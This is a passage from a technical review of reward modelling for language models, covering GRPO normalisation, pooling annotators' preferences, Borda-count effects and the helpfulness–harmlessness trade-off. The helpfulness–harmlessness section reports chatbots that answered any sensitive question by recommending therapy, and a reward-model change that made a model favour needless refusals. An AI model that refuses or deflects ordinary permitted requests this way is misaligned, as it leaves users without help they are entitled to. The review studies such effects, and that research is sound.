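Before the division, the nearly unanimous group counts 44% as much as the evenly split one, and afterwards 66%. The same happens on very hard questions, with one correct answer in eight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* calls this a difficulty bias, and its corrected algorithm, Dr. GRPO, omits the division. After the division, the one wrong answer in the nearly unanimous group has an advantage of −2.65, compared with −1 for a wrong answer in the evenly split group, but the nearly unanimous group as a whole still counts for less. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes the division as favouring nearly settled questions over contested ones, which is true of the single odd answer but not of the whole group.

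*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) argues that the main variants differ only in what they do with the group's standard deviation. GRPO divides by it, Dr. GRPO doesn't, and DAPO drops the groups where it is zero, which are those whose answers are all correct or all wrong. The centred rewards in these groups are all zero, so GRPO learns nothing from them and can't distinguish complete success from complete failure.

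Adding invented failures to an all-correct group can restore a signal. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that one such failure gives each of eight correct answers an advantage of 0.33, and eight failures give 0.97. But it reports that larger advantages didn't improve performance.

*Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) shows that when unanimous groups are dropped, the mean of the remaining groups overestimates the success rate on hard questions and underestimates it on easy ones. If the policy answers a question correctly 10% of the time, groups of four that contain both correct and wrong answers have an average success rate of 29%. Correct answers to hard questions therefore get too small an advantage, and dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error without removing it. If developers keep the unanimous groups in the average, the error disappears for centred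 rewards, apart from a factor of (G − 1)/G for groups of size G, which is the same for every prompt.

The unequal weights can also be useful. If correct answers are rare, dividing by a small standard deviation strengthens the signal from the few that occur. *Part I* (2025), a review of techniques for training reasoning models, defends the normalisation on similar grounds. The practical difference may also be small. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) trained a one-billion-parameter model on school mathematics. Dr. GRPO reached accuracies of 0.529 and 0.544 in two runs, compared with 0.526 for standard GRPO. The larger gain, 0.018, is close to the 0.015 difference between the two Dr. GRPO runs. The runs lasted only 80 steps, so they are weak evidence about longer training.

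The choice matters more when a response's reward depends on the rest of its group. Suppose developers want varied answers and give each of two responses a bonus of 1 if they differ. Both get the same bonus, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The proof that offsets are harmless doesn't cover this case, because the bonus depends on what the policy wrote and not just on the prompt. With larger groups, subtracting the mean leaves some of the signal, but *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* calculates that dividing by the standard deviation then shifts the probabilities the policy settles on by up to 0.19. Models with nine billion parameters ended up within 0.01 of the predicted values.

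## Comparing and pooling annotators

Choices between responses don't determine the level of the rewards or their unit, the size of one step on the scale. The unit matters because the policy that training aims for depends on how far apart the rewards are. If all the labels came from one person, the unknown unit would be easy to handle, because doubling both every reward and the strength of the penalty leaves the policy unchanged. But preference datasets combine labels from many people, and a step on one person's scale may be larger than a step on another's.

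### The unidentified unit

People don't always make the same choice between the same two responses. A model of choice can allow for this by dividing the difference in utility by a number s, which measures the random variation in a person's judgements:

P(y over y′) = σ((u(y) − u(y′))/s).

Suppose an annotator prefers y to y′ 88% of the time. This fits a utility difference of 2 with s = 1, since σ(2) is about 0.88, but it also fits a difference of 10 with s = 5. The choices determine only the ratio of the utility difference to s, so a large reward gap may mean a strong preference or just consistent choosing. Developers who fit a Bradley–Terry model set s to 1 for everyone, and so measure rewards in units of noise.

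In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, Liu, Lu and Sun (2025) let s vary by multiplying the reward difference by a scale (1/s in the formula above) that depends on the annotator's characteristics, such as age. Only the product of scale and reward affects the choices, so they have to fix part of the scale in advance to separate the two. If all annotators agree about the rewards, the labels can still show that one annotator's scale is four times another's, but not whether that annotator cares four times as much or is four times as consistent.

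The same problem appears if careless people choose at random. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, study chatbot users who choose between responses from two different models. If people prefer model A's response in 60% of comparisons, a fully attentive user will pick model A 60% of the time. But if people always prefer model A, a user who pays attention to only one comparison in five and guesses on the rest will also pick it 60% of the time (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5). The choices alone can't distinguish these explanations, so Cai and Li suggest having experts label a few dozen comparisons to estimate how often model A is better.

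### Comparing people by their choices

Critics of ipsative scores reject comparisons between people because the scores omit each person's overall level. Pooling preference labels to find the response with the highest average utility doesn't require that level, but it does require a common unit, which rankings also lack. Suppose two people have scores of (6, 5, 4) and (9, 5, 1) on three traits. Their overall levels are equal and they rank the traits in the same order, but the second person's scores are four times as spread out. If their judgements are equally noisy, the second person will choose more consistently. A psychologist who doesn't know how noisy their judgements are can't infer the spread of their scores from how consistently they choose.

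This link to ipsative scores is an inference, but economists have long known the underlying problem as the interpersonal comparison of utility. Multiplying all of one person's utilities by ten needn't change any of that person's choices, but it can change which option has the highest average utility in a group. In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) use John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem to justify average utility as a goal. The theorem leads to a weighted sum of people's utilities but doesn't determine the weights, and changing a person's weight has the same effect as changing the unit of that person's utility.

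Giving annotators the same rating scale doesn't make their ratings comparable. *PEBS* (2026) notes that some annotators stretch a 0 to 100 scale, some compress it and some start from a different baseline. In an example from *The Authenticity Gap in Human Evaluation* (2022), one person uses only the range from 0 to 10 and another only the range from 90 to 100. The paper cites a proof by Craig Boutilier that average utility can be estimated if everyone agrees on the best and worst outcomes and on the utility of each. That condition might hold in machine translation, where researchers can show annotators a correct and an incorrect translation as the two ends of the scale. It's much less plausible for questions where people disagree about which answer is worst.

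### How pooling can reverse the order

Suppose four annotators compare responses y and y′. Response y is better by 4 units of utility for the first annotator and worse by 1 unit for each of the other three. The average difference is (4 − 1 − 1 − 1)/4 = +0.25, so y has the higher average utility.

If s is 1 for everyone, the first annotator chooses y with probability σ(4), or 0.98, and each of the others with probability σ(−1), or 0.27. A label from a randomly selected annotator therefore favours y with probability

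(0.98 + 3 × 0.27)/4 ≈ 0.45.

A reward model that matches this probability gives y a reward 0.21 lower than y′, even though y has the higher average utility. This happens because the logistic function is S-shaped and levels off, so no preference, however strong, can raise the probability of a choice above 1. If the first annotator preferred y by 40 units instead of 4, the average utility difference would rise to 9.25, but the pooled probability would still be only 0.45.

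The example assumes that all four annotators' utilities have a common unit, which can't be inferred from their choices. Here are three sets of utilities and noise levels that produce exactly the same choices.

| Assumption | First annotator: difference, s | Each of the others: difference, s | Average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is equally noisy | +4, 1 | −1, 1 | +0.25 |
| The first is more consistent | +1, 0.25 | −1, 1 | −0.5 |
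| The others are less consistent | +4, 1 | −4, 4 | −2 |

The pooled reward has the wrong sign only in the first row. Whether pooling has caused an error therefore depends on something that cannot be learned from any number of labels.

Aouad and colleagues give a similar example with two kinds of user and the same noise for everyone. Seventy percent of users prefer an option by 1 unit, and the other 30% oppose it by M units. At M = 4, the average preference is −0.5, but the pooled probability of choosing the option is 0.517. That probability never falls below 0.51, however large M becomes, so the fitted reward always favours the option.

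They also work out whose preferences count most. If utility is a weighted sum of features, and the feature differences between responses follow a normal distribution, the fitted weights are proportional to an average of the users' own weights in which unpredictable users count more. The multiplier is the variance of a user's choices, p(1 − p), averaged over pairs. For a pair that a user decides one way 98% of the time, this is 0.020, compared with 0.197 for a pair that a user decides one way 73% of the time. (Aouad and colleagues conclude that the fit ignores the most confident users in the limit. Under their own assumptions, however, the multiplier shrinks only as fast as the user's weights grow, so such users' influence levels off above zero.)

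Their remedy, the sign estimator, chooses rewards that agree with as many labels as possible instead of minimising the logistic loss. If people's utilities are spread symmetrically around the average, the majority always prefers the response with the higher average utility, so this gives the right order. In simulations with artificial users modelled on real people, it reduced disagreement with the population's average preferences from 12% to 8%. It would not help with the four annotators above, whose utilities aren't symmetric. Three of the four prefer y′, so the sign estimator would rank y′ higher, as the pooled reward does.

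### Pooled rewards and the Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that a pooled reward ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule. They define a response's Borda count as the average probability that people prefer it to the other responses. With more than two responses, this ranking doesn't always follow the majority.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof. The loss is lowest when its slope with respect to every reward is zero, which happens when each response's average win rate predicted by the model equals its average win rate in the data. Raising a response's reward always raises its predicted win rate, so the response with the higher win rate must have the higher reward. Parts of this result go back to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and Bradley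 and Terry independently rediscovered them.

Suppose five annotators always choose according to their rankings of three responses. Three rank the responses A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A.

| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 |

A majority prefers A to each of the others, but a reward model fitted to all three pairs gives B the highest reward, because nobody ranks B last. If the developer had left out C, A would have had the highest reward. The ranking of two responses depends on what else people compared them with, much as a person's ipsative score on one trait depends on the other traits in the questionnaire. Halpern and colleagues point out that language models often produce many near-copies of the same answer. Adding copies of C would increase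 B's lead.

The proof assumes that every response has its own free reward. In practice a reward model uses the same parameters for all responses, which can make the problem worse. Halpern and colleagues report a proof that a linear reward model can rank two responses in the wrong order even if every annotator agrees about them, because the same weights must also fit the comparisons between other responses.

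Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects the labels but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They imagine a chatbot that advises school students on applying to college. Most users come from families with high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for students from poorer families. A chatbot trained on all users' pooled preferences stops mentioning the grant. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but the few who need the money lose a lot. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always rank responses correctly by average utility from comparisons affected by hidden context, even with unlimited data.

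They also tested a hidden context in real data. In one public dataset, half the labels show which response is more helpful and the other half which is less harmful, but a reward model trained on both isn't given information about which question the annotator answered. The researchers tested reward models on pairs of responses to prompts designed to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. A model trained on the helpfulness labels scored the harmful response higher in 52.4% of pairs, compared with 3.7% for one trained on the harmlessness labels and 25.1% for one trained on both.

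They then trained a model that gives each response a range of possible utilities instead of a single number. Scoring responses by the bottom of this range lowered the rate to 13.4%. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the standard model. This method flags responses on which the labels conflict but doesn't determine how much the two sides care.

### How much average utility pooling can lose

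*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) defines a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that the method may achieve only half of what was possible. The paper assumes that everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1 and that everyone's choices are equally noisy. Its results therefore show how much average utility can be lost by training on choices even when annotators share a common unit of utility.

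Write b for 1/s, so that a larger b means more consistent choices. If each person makes only one comparison and there are many possible responses, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(b/2) × (1 + e^(−b))/(1 − e^(−b)).

Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion for standard reward models is at most the square of this number if no penalty keeps the policy close to its starting point.

| b | Chance of choosing a response with utility 1 over one with utility 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard reward models |
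|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

More consistent choices make it harder to learn how much better one response is than another. Annotators who sometimes pick the worse response do so more often when the two are close in quality, so the frequency of these mistakes indicates the size of the gap. That information is missing when an annotator always picks the better response.

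The proof uses a small minority with a strong preference. In its example, b = 5 and 2.5% of people assign a utility of 1 to response a and 0 to every other response. The rest assign 0 to a and 0.01 to every other response. The minority nearly always chooses a, and the majority chooses against it slightly more than half the time, so a wins half of its comparisons. All the other comparisons are also evenly split. The labels therefore don't distinguish a from the other responses, although its average utility is about 0.025 and theirs is just under 0.01.

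When training penalizes moving away from the starting policy, the distortion of standard methods can grow exponentially in b. This can happen if most comparisons involve a response the policy hardly ever produces. The reward model then fits those comparisons well, but at the expense of accuracy on the responses the policy has to choose between.

An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback reaches the lowest possible distortion with or without the penalty. Developers who use it look for a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy the penalty allows. They do this without fitting a reward.

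Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend this guarantee to groups of users, including overlapping ones. They also prove that the loss nearly disappears in a group whose members share a favourite response, provided that the penalty allows the policy to choose it. They simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with ordinary Nash learning. They treat the ratings as utilities, so this test also depends on the assumption that one point on the scale means the same to everyone.

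### When people overlook a difference

So far s has belonged to the annotator, but it may also vary from one comparison to the next. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are about equally good from those that are hard because the difference is difficult to notice. An error buried in a long proof may matter a great deal and still leave annotators evenly split. In Xing's model, the logarithm of the odds of choosing one response over another is

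d + a × Δ,

where Δ is the difference in reward that people would see after careful thought, a is the attention they give to it and d is a default, such as a habit of picking the first response or the longer one.

Xing shows that comparisons alone can't separate rewards, attention and defaults. Any rewards and any amounts of attention can reproduce the choices exactly, given the right defaults. Even without defaults, any set of rewards that agrees with the majority on every pair will fit if attention can vary freely. A larger model or more labels of the same kind wouldn't help separate them.

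Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when annotators agree about values. In Xing's example, responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. People easily notice that B is better than C, but A's advantages are harder to see.

| Pair | True difference | Attention | Log-odds | Share choosing the better response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| A and C | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
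| B and C | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

Most people choose correctly in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model ranks B above A because B has the higher Borda count. B wins an average of 64% of its comparisons (40% against A and 88% against C), while A wins an average of 60%.

Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds for A over B, B over C and C over A must add up to zero. Here they add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2.0. Xing looked for such cycles in 15,001 Chatbot Arena votes on 74 pairs of language models. Cycles made up 4.2% of the variation in the log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% expected from chance alone (p = 0.008).

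This doesn't establish that limited attention is the cause, because pooling different people and prompts can also produce cycles, as Xing acknowledges. The effect is also small, since the best single set of scores loses about 0.003 bits of information per comparison, and part of that is sampling noise. But a good fit wouldn't prove that the rewards are right, because some defaults leave no cycles. For example, if people always favour a familiar format, a Bradley–Terry model can fit this preference perfectly by giving that format a higher reward.

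### Inconsistent annotators

If some annotators choose less consistently than others, developers might want to give them less weight or leave them out. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), provides evidence on how much difference this would make. The study uses ratings from 0 to 100 rather than choices, so it tests the annotators and not the Bradley–Terry model.

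The researchers looked for cases where one person rated two very similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms, where 100 annotators rated how harmful prompts were. One person in PRISM rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. A PluriHarms annotator gave harm ratings of 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help with sabotaging a nuclear reactor.

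They then divided the PluriHarms annotators into a more consistent and a less consistent half. The more consistent half gave harm ratings that were 13.2 points higher on average. Filtering out highly inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. (The paper's abstract also presents the 13.2 points as an effect of filtering, but they are the gap between the two halves. Removing one of two equal halves would move the overall average by only about half as much.)

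Inconsistent annotators in these data therefore tend to hold different opinions from consistent ones, so their inconsistency doesn't just average out as noise. A developer who gives consistent annotators more weight also makes the verdicts stricter, and we can't conclude that the stricter verdicts are better. An annotator who rated every prompt 100 would be perfectly consistent, which may explain part of the link between consistency and high ratings. Ghafouri and colleagues say it's still an open question whether filtering annotators by consistency improves reward models.

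Measurement non-invariance, which is easy to confuse with ipsativity, means that people understand the same question differently. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative, and another may take it to mean emotionally supportive. Each can answer consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. Ipsative scores, in contrast, lack an absolute level even when everyone understands the question the same way. Ratings on a well-anchored scale could restore that level, but averaging them would still mix two qualities if people disagreed about what "helpful" means. Psychologists look for non-invariance by checking whether people from different groups who have the same standing on a trait answer an item differently.

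### The case for majority-like pooling

Developers can reasonably aim for something other than average utility. If they can't tell whether a person has strong preferences or just chooses consistently, they have some reason to limit how much any one person's preferences can count, and the logistic function does this automatically. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example of pooling doing harm, but they also warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Halpern and colleagues note that the Borda count favours responses that hardly anyone strongly objects to, which may suit a chatbot that serves millions of people. The usual complaint about the Borda count is that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

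This defence works less well in the college example, where we know from outside the labels that losing a grant matters more than reading an unwanted paragraph, so it would be wrong to treat the two preferences as equally strong. For a disagreement about tone or humour, we may have no such knowledge, and counting people roughly equally seems fair.

Annotators can also manipulate the Borda count. In the example with five annotators, the three who prefer A could pretend to prefer C to B. B's count would then fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and A would win with 0.6. Developers who want the majority's choice can take a majority vote on each pair before fitting the reward model, as many already do. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to Copeland's, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. Copeland's rule would put A first even if every annotator answered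 honestly, but it discards the size of each majority.

Recording who made each choice would give developers more options. With one comparison per person, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one that is evenly split between strong opposing views. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell such populations apart, under certain assumptions about how utilities depend on the responses' features. Latent-trait models of annotators, such as Thurstonian item response theory, also rely on linked choices by the same person. Signals of preference strength, such as response times, could help too. Kaufmann and colleagues compare these signals only within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by a single annotator, so their method doesn't need a common unit for different people.

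## Correlations and factors among qualities such as helpfulness and safety

A reward model combines qualities such as helpfulness and safety into one number. Developers want to know how these qualities are related, because if they conflict, improving one worsens the other. Psychologists use correlations and factor analysis to study how traits are related, but constant-sum scoring distorts the results of both. Comparing responses to a single prompt can also be misleading, but for a different reason.

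### What differences between responses leave out

Suppose people score four responses on two qualities.

| Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, first | 8 | 6 |
| Prompt A, second | 6 | 8 |
| Prompt B, first | 3 | 1 |
| Prompt B, second | 1 | 3 |

Across all four responses, helpfulness and harmlessness have a correlation of 0.72, because both responses to prompt A are more helpful and more harmless than either response to prompt B. But for each prompt, the more helpful response is less harmless by as much as it is more helpful, so the differences between responses to the same prompt have a correlation of −1.

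In general, a score is the prompt's average plus the response's deviation from it. If averages and deviations are unrelated, the covariance between two qualities splits into two parts:

total covariance = between-prompt covariance + within-prompt covariance.

Subtracting one response's scores from those of another response to the same prompt cancels the prompt averages. If the two responses are sampled independently, the differences have twice the within-prompt variance and covariance, so the correlation between differences in two qualities equals the within-prompt correlation.

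Suppose each quality has a variance of 1 between prompts and 1 within them, and the two qualities correlate at +0.8 between prompts and −0.4 within them. The total covariance is 0.8 − 0.4 = 0.4 and the total variance of each quality is 2, so the total correlation is +0.2. The differences between two responses to the same prompt have a covariance of −0.8 and a variance of 2, so their correlation is −0.4.

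This negative correlation is a real property of responses to the same prompt, not the −1/(k−1) that constant-sum scoring forces on k scales. Ipsative scoring subtracts a response's average score across qualities from its score on each one, whereas a pairwise comparison subtracts the other response's score on the same quality. The table holds the between-prompt correlation at +0.8 and varies the within-prompt correlation.

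| Within-prompt correlation | Total correlation | Correlation of differences | Correlation if each response's two scores had a constant sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.4 | 0.2 | −0.4 | −1 |
| 0 | 0.4 | 0 | −1 |
| 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 | −1 |

Developers who want the best response to a given prompt need the within-prompt correlation, so they lose nothing. But it would be a mistake to read the −0.4 correlation as the general relationship between helpfulness and harmlessness.

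Ordinary labels contain even less, because they record one overall winner and not a winner on each quality. If annotators choose separately on two qualities, and the differences follow a normal distribution with correlation ρ, the same response wins on both in a share

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

of pairs. For ρ = −0.4 this is 37%. Researchers could therefore work back from the choices to the within-prompt correlation, much as Thurstonian item response theory infers trait correlations from questionnaire choices. More choices of this kind would still not reveal the between-prompt correlation.

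### Where a constant sum does arise

Suppose researchers ask annotators whether accuracy, tone or safety decided each choice. After 100 choices, each annotator's three tallies add up to 100. If the tallies vary equally across annotators, the correlations between them average −0.5, whatever the annotators care about.

Letting people give several reasons removes the constant-sum constraint. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a language model to extract the core arguments from written human critiques of response pairs. They also find that language models acting as judges give flawed reasons for 20 to 30% of their correct choices. A tally of such a model's stated reasons would therefore be unreliable even without the constraint.

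Attribute weights can have a constant sum too. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) built ArmoRM, one of the reward models in the HelpSteer tests, and describe it in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. ArmoRM predicts 19 ratings for each response, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A second network, the gating layer, reads the prompt and gives each rating a weight. The weights can't be negative and must add up to one, so the reward is a weighted average of the ratings.

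The constant sum applies to the weights, not to the ratings. If the weights vary equally across prompts, their average correlation is −1/18, or about −0.06. But if two qualities took nearly all the weight, their weights would correlate close to −1. A negative correlation between the weights for safety and helpfulness would then be weak evidence that people trade one for the other. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) combines ArmoRM's outputs in pairs with weights that sum to one, so the two weights in each pair can only move in opposite directions.

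When Wang, Xiong and colleagues fit ArmoRM's gating layer to pairwise preferences, they multiply the rewards by a scaling number that starts at 100. This number is the same for every prompt, so it can't show that the qualities matter more for some prompts than for others. ArmoRM needs a large multiplier because its reward differences are tiny. *reward-lens* (2026) reports typical differences of 0.02 to 0.10, compared with 4 to 10 for a Skywork reward model.

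The ratings have the opposite problem, because most correlate strongly with verbosity. Wang, Xiong and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity rating from each of the others until that correlation is zero. If two ratings each correlate 0.7 with verbosity and 0.4 with each other, the adjusted ratings correlate (0.4 − 0.49)/(1 − 0.49), or −0.18. Removing a shared component can therefore make a positive correlation negative, as centring does, but here the sign depends on the data. If the two ratings had correlated 0.6, the adjusted correlation would be +0.22.

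The way pairs are selected can also impose a nearly constant sum. Suppose the differences between two responses in helpfulness and harmlessness are unrelated, each with a standard deviation of 1, and a developer keeps only pairs that are nearly tied overall, where the two differences add up to between −0.5 and 0.5. A response that is well ahead on one quality must then be behind on the other, and the differences in the selected pairs correlate −0.92. Keeping only pairs with a clear overall winner makes the correlation positive instead.

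### Helpfulness and harmlessness

The best-known evidence of a conflict between qualities comes from *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers, at the AI company Anthropic, collected two datasets and gave crowdworkers different instructions for each. For helpfulness, crowdworkers asked a chatbot for help and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses. For harmlessness, crowdworkers tried to provoke harmful behaviour, such as help with planning a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response.

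Bai and colleagues trained reward models on mixtures of helpfulness and harmlessness data, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, with 42,000 comparisons in each mixture. Models trained on only one kind of data did significantly worse than chance on the other. The researchers took this as evidence that the two objectives are anti-correlated.

Part of the conflict is surely real. A detailed answer helps a bank robber more than a refusal does, and it also does more harm. But the harmlessness data consists of responses to provocative prompts, so a below-chance score on it doesn't show that helpful responses to ordinary prompts tend to be harmful. Each comparison also had a label for only one quality, so we can't calculate a correlation between the qualities from the labels.

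Helpfulness and harmlessness do not seem to conflict on every prompt, since larger reward models lose much less accuracy on helpfulness when harmlessness is given more weight. Raising the weight on harmlessness from 1 to 10 cut that accuracy by 7.4% for a model with 13 million parameters but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. Bai and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at separating harmful requests from reasonable ones, which would let them apply a different standard to each.

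The instructions to crowdworkers contributed as well. For the harmlessness data, they always continued the conversation with the worse response, so the chatbots learned what to avoid but not what a good answer looked like. A plain refusal was probably enough for a very high score. Earlier in the project, many of the trained chatbots answered any remotely sensitive question by recommending therapy or professional help. The researchers would have preferred a chatbot that explains why a request is harmful and tries to talk the user out of it. They believed the opposite instructions for helpfulness and harmlessness had made it harder to train for both, and advised others to have users pick the better response. Researchers still use the two datasets as separate objectives, for example in *Multi-Objective Exploration and Preference Optimization via Mutual Information* (2026).

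Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, avoid this problem by labelling the same pairs for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Counting how often the more helpful response is also the more harmless one would give the within-prompt relationship for these pairs, unaffected by differences in prompts or responses. They also collected overall preference labels, and used both kinds of label to train three language models. The table shows how often the newest model, Alpaca3, beat its original version after this training.

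| Labels | Wins on helpfulness | Wins on harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| One overall preference | 82.5% | 86.8% |
| Separate preferences | 87.8% | 92.5% |

Helpfulness and safety both improved in both cases, so the original model was well short of any point where improving one would require worsening the other. Separate labels improved both qualities more, but Ji and colleagues also used a different training algorithm with them, so the labels may not be the only reason for the larger gains.

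Annotators also agree more when they judge each quality separately. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), they agreed 69.0% of the time about helpfulness and 66.5% about safety, but only 61.7% when one label had to cover both. People may agree more about how helpful and safe each response is than about how to weigh the two qualities. Annotators who judge both qualities the same way can then still give conflicting overall labels because their priorities differ.

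### Principal components of preference data

Researchers have also looked for structure in ordinary preference labels without choosing the qualities in advance. In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) convert each response into a list of numbers taken from inside a language model. For about 550,000 pairs, they subtract the rejected response's list from the chosen one's, then run a principal components analysis on the differences. Each component then serves as a separate reward model.

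Some components match recognisable qualities. When the numbers came from the smaller of two existing reward models, one component picked the preferred response in 96% of pairs that tested humour and entertainment, compared with 69% for an ordinary reward layer trained on the same data. The researchers chose the best of 100 components using the test pairs themselves, which inflates its score. But luck can't explain the result, because the best of 100 random guessers would score about 64% on 80 pairs.

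These components mainly describe how the responses differ and depend very little on which ones people chose. Reversing a label turns a difference z into −z, but the analysis uses products of the entries of z, which stay the same when every sign flips. Labels affect the result only through the average difference, which the method subtracts at the start. A large component may therefore reflect something that varies a lot between responses but nobody cares about.

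Luo and colleagues give a mathematical argument for linking the components to preferences, though they call the link approximate. They replace 1 − σ(x) with 1/2 + cx for small x and arrive at

cΣw = 2λw,

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the differences, w holds the reward weights and λ is a positive penalty on large weights. This would make w a principal component if c were positive. But c is −1/4, because 1 − σ(x) falls as x rises, and the only solution is then w = 0. The argument fails, so the case for the components rests on the experiments.

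In those experiments, the largest component scored 73.5% on RewardBench, about the same as the trained layer's 73.3%. This is probably because the numbers came from an existing reward model, whose earlier training had already made responses differ most in ways that people care about. Such a dominant component can raise many qualities at once, unlike the components of a questionnaire, which centring forces to be contrasts.

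Luo and colleagues weight the components for a particular quality or user by how well each predicts a few labelled pairs. This raised average accuracy on five qualities from 71% for the ordinary layer to 90%. Random directions weighted the same way reached 85%, so most of the gain didn't require principal components.

For each quality, the component weights add up to one. The researchers found a correlation of −0.46 between the weights for scientific rigour and those for general chat, and suggested that rigour may conflict with other preferences. The constant sum does not explain this negative correlation, because it lowers correlations between components across qualities, whereas this correlation is between qualities across components. With 100 equally variable components, the constant sum lowers the correlations between components by about 0.01 on average.

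A simpler explanation is that the two sets of pairs come from different benchmarks, and nobody had to choose between a rigorous answer and a chatty one. The correlation of −0.46 means that components that predict the labels well in one set tend to predict them less well in the other.

### How the choice of pairs shapes the results

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, study separately how the responses in a dataset differ and which of those differences predict people's choices. The principal components mix the two. If both responses in every pair express secular values, for example, the dataset can't show whether people prefer such values. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes the difference between the responses in each pair using a few of 32 learned features. A language model then puts the features into words, and a regression estimates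 how each one affects a response's chance of being chosen.

In two of the seven datasets that Movva and colleagues studied, PRISM and Community Alignment, annotators received the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's responses came from 21 language models and differ mainly in style and in whether they engage with the question. Community Alignment used a single model to write four responses with diverse values, and these differ in content, such as environmental issues or optimism. Movva and colleagues attribute the contrast to how each dataset's responses were produced. A factor analysis of either dataset would therefore partly reflect its sampling method.

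Such features are easy to misread. In Community Alignment, emphasising sustainability lowers a response's chance of winning by 34 percentage points, although most of the annotators place themselves in the political centre or on the left. Sustainability was irrelevant to those prompts, so comparing responses to them can't show how much people value it when it is relevant.

Preferences about the same quality can also differ between datasets. In data from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), refusing a request lowers a response's chance of winning by 31 percentage points. In Bai and colleagues' data, going along with a violent or illegal request lowers that chance by 14 points. The datasets differ in their users and instructions, and a developer who mixes them might mistake that difference for a conflict between safety and what people want.

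Movva and colleagues reversed up to 1,000 LMArena labels, mostly from pairs where an unsafe response had beaten a refusal. Reversing 1,000 labels raised a reward model's accuracy on a safety test from 8.9% to 46.2% (guessing would give 25%), with no clear loss in its other abilities.

A small group of pairs can also create an apparent trade-off during training. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning in Practice*, changed the weights of 74,508 training pairs to make a reward model less biased towards long responses. This reduced the bias, but accuracy fell by 44.1 points on one set of safety prompts that a chatbot should answer. It looked as if reducing the length bias had made the model favour needless refusals.

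The researchers traced much of the fall to 2,112 pairs in which a short refusal had lost to a response at least twice as long. These pairs made up under 3% of the data. When the researchers restored the pairs' original weights, the fall shrank to 13.3 points, and the correction for length did not weaken.

Pairwise comparisons limit other feature methods to different degrees. *SAFER* (2025) selects safety features that differ strongly between chosen and rejected responses, so it would miss a safety problem that both responses share. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes each response separately, so researchers could study how its features vary together across prompts, although pairwise comparisons still determine how those features affect the reward.

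### Separating the explanations

An apparent conflict between two qualities may be a real trade-off, or it may come from the choice of pairs, different instructions or relative scoring. To find out which, researchers could ask people to rate several responses to each of many prompts on both qualities, and also to choose between the same responses on each quality.

| Explanation | Test | Result that would support it |
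|---|---|---|
| Relative scoring | Correlate the ratings before and after subtracting prompt averages | The conflict appears only after subtraction, and the choices show it too |
| Choice of pairs | Use new response sources and random pairs | The within-prompt correlation changes substantially |
| Different instructions | Ask both questions about the same pairs | The conflict shrinks |
| Real trade-off | Search widely for responses that do well on both qualities | Beyond some point, every gain in one quality costs some of the other |

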